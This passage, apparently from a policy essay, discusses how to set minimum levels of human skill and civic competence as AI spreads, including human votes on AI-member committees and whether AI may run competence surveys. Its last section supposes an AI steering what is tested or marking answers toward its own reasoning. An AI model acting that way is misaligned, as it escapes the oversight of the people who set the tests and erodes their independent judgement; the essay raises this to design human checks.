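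Averaging the four answers would be a mistake, because the lowest score is more informative. A country that scored 90 out of 100 on the first, second and fourth questions and zero on training successors would average 67.5, which sounds tolerable, but it would lose the skill as its experts retired. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Codebook* (2026) offers a precedent for keeping scores separate. It describes 155 indicators covering 174 countries and deliberately provides no overall democracy score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that society's capacity to control AI has no agreed measure on a single scale.

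### Setting a minimum

For some skills, we can estimate the minimum number of people from the task. In the earlier example, a grid restart needed 150 operators, 8 retired each year, and replacements took four years to train. A country that had stopped recruiting would therefore have to resume while it still had 182 operators, or 190 if the government needed a year to decide. So the warning level has to be above the minimum, and higher still if training takes longer.

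We can't use a calculation like this to determine how many citizens must be able to weigh a public question. The number would be much higher under Lafont's theory than under Christiano's, and the evidence doesn't settle it either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a call for research into the tipping points beyond which people's influence is badly compromised, but it says the idea of gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone.

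A somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful. PIAAC counts adults as having low literacy if they score below 226 points. Someone with 225 reads about as well as someone with 226, but a fixed line lets a government see whether the group below it is growing. A civic test could give adults a real refusal letter and an hour without AI, and ask them to find the reason and say how they would challenge it. The first round would show what share of adults can do this now, and parliament could then decide how far to let that share fall.

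Moon and Boudreaux suggest a different kind of minimum for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They want policymakers to consider requiring a certain level of human presence in decisive coalitions. On the committee with three AI members, this could mean raising the number of votes needed from three to four, so that no rule could pass without a human vote. Such a requirement is easy to check, but one person who always agreed with the AI would satisfy it, so it would also need a test of competence.

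Whoever sets a minimum will have interests of their own. A finance ministry will want it low, because maintaining unused skills costs money, and professional bodies will want it high, because it protects their members' jobs. It is probably best for an independent body to propose the figures and publish its reasons, and for parliament to vote on the figures. This is close to Pettit's argument for independent electoral commissions, and it leaves the final decision with people whom voters can remove. International tests are cheaper and allow comparisons, but they give some of the choice to the people who design them. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of what the new PISA test will count as media and AI literacy. Two OECD staff and six academics wrote it, and schools in dozens of countries may end up teaching to it.

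A minimum level of competence for the public must also never become a condition for voting. Southern states in the US used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests. A survey avoids some of this danger because it needs only a random sample and nobody has to learn any individual's score. If too few people pass, the government should have to respond by offering classes and also by opening advice offices or simplifying the rule.

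### Whether AI may run the test

AI could make such a survey much cheaper by translating the questions, writing new versions each year so that people couldn't memorise the answers, and marking thousands of written replies overnight. A benevolent AI would presumably do this honestly, and might be the first to report that people were losing a skill they needed.

But an AI that chose what to test would have a form of agenda control. If it left out the ability to organise against an official decision, nobody would see a decline in it. An AI that marked the tests might also, without any bad intent, give higher marks on contested questions to people who reasoned as it did. If people learned to think like the AI to get better marks, their scores would rise as their judgement became less independent.

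People should choose the competences and the pass mark, and AI could do most of the routine work under supervision. If it marked 10,000 replies, human examiners could mark 500 of them again without seeing its marks, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. Where the marks differed, the examiners would have to decide whether they or the AI had misjudged the answer. Every few years, people should run a smaller survey without AI, from writing the questions to adding up the results. If the country couldn't find enough people to run it, that would be more worrying than a low average score.
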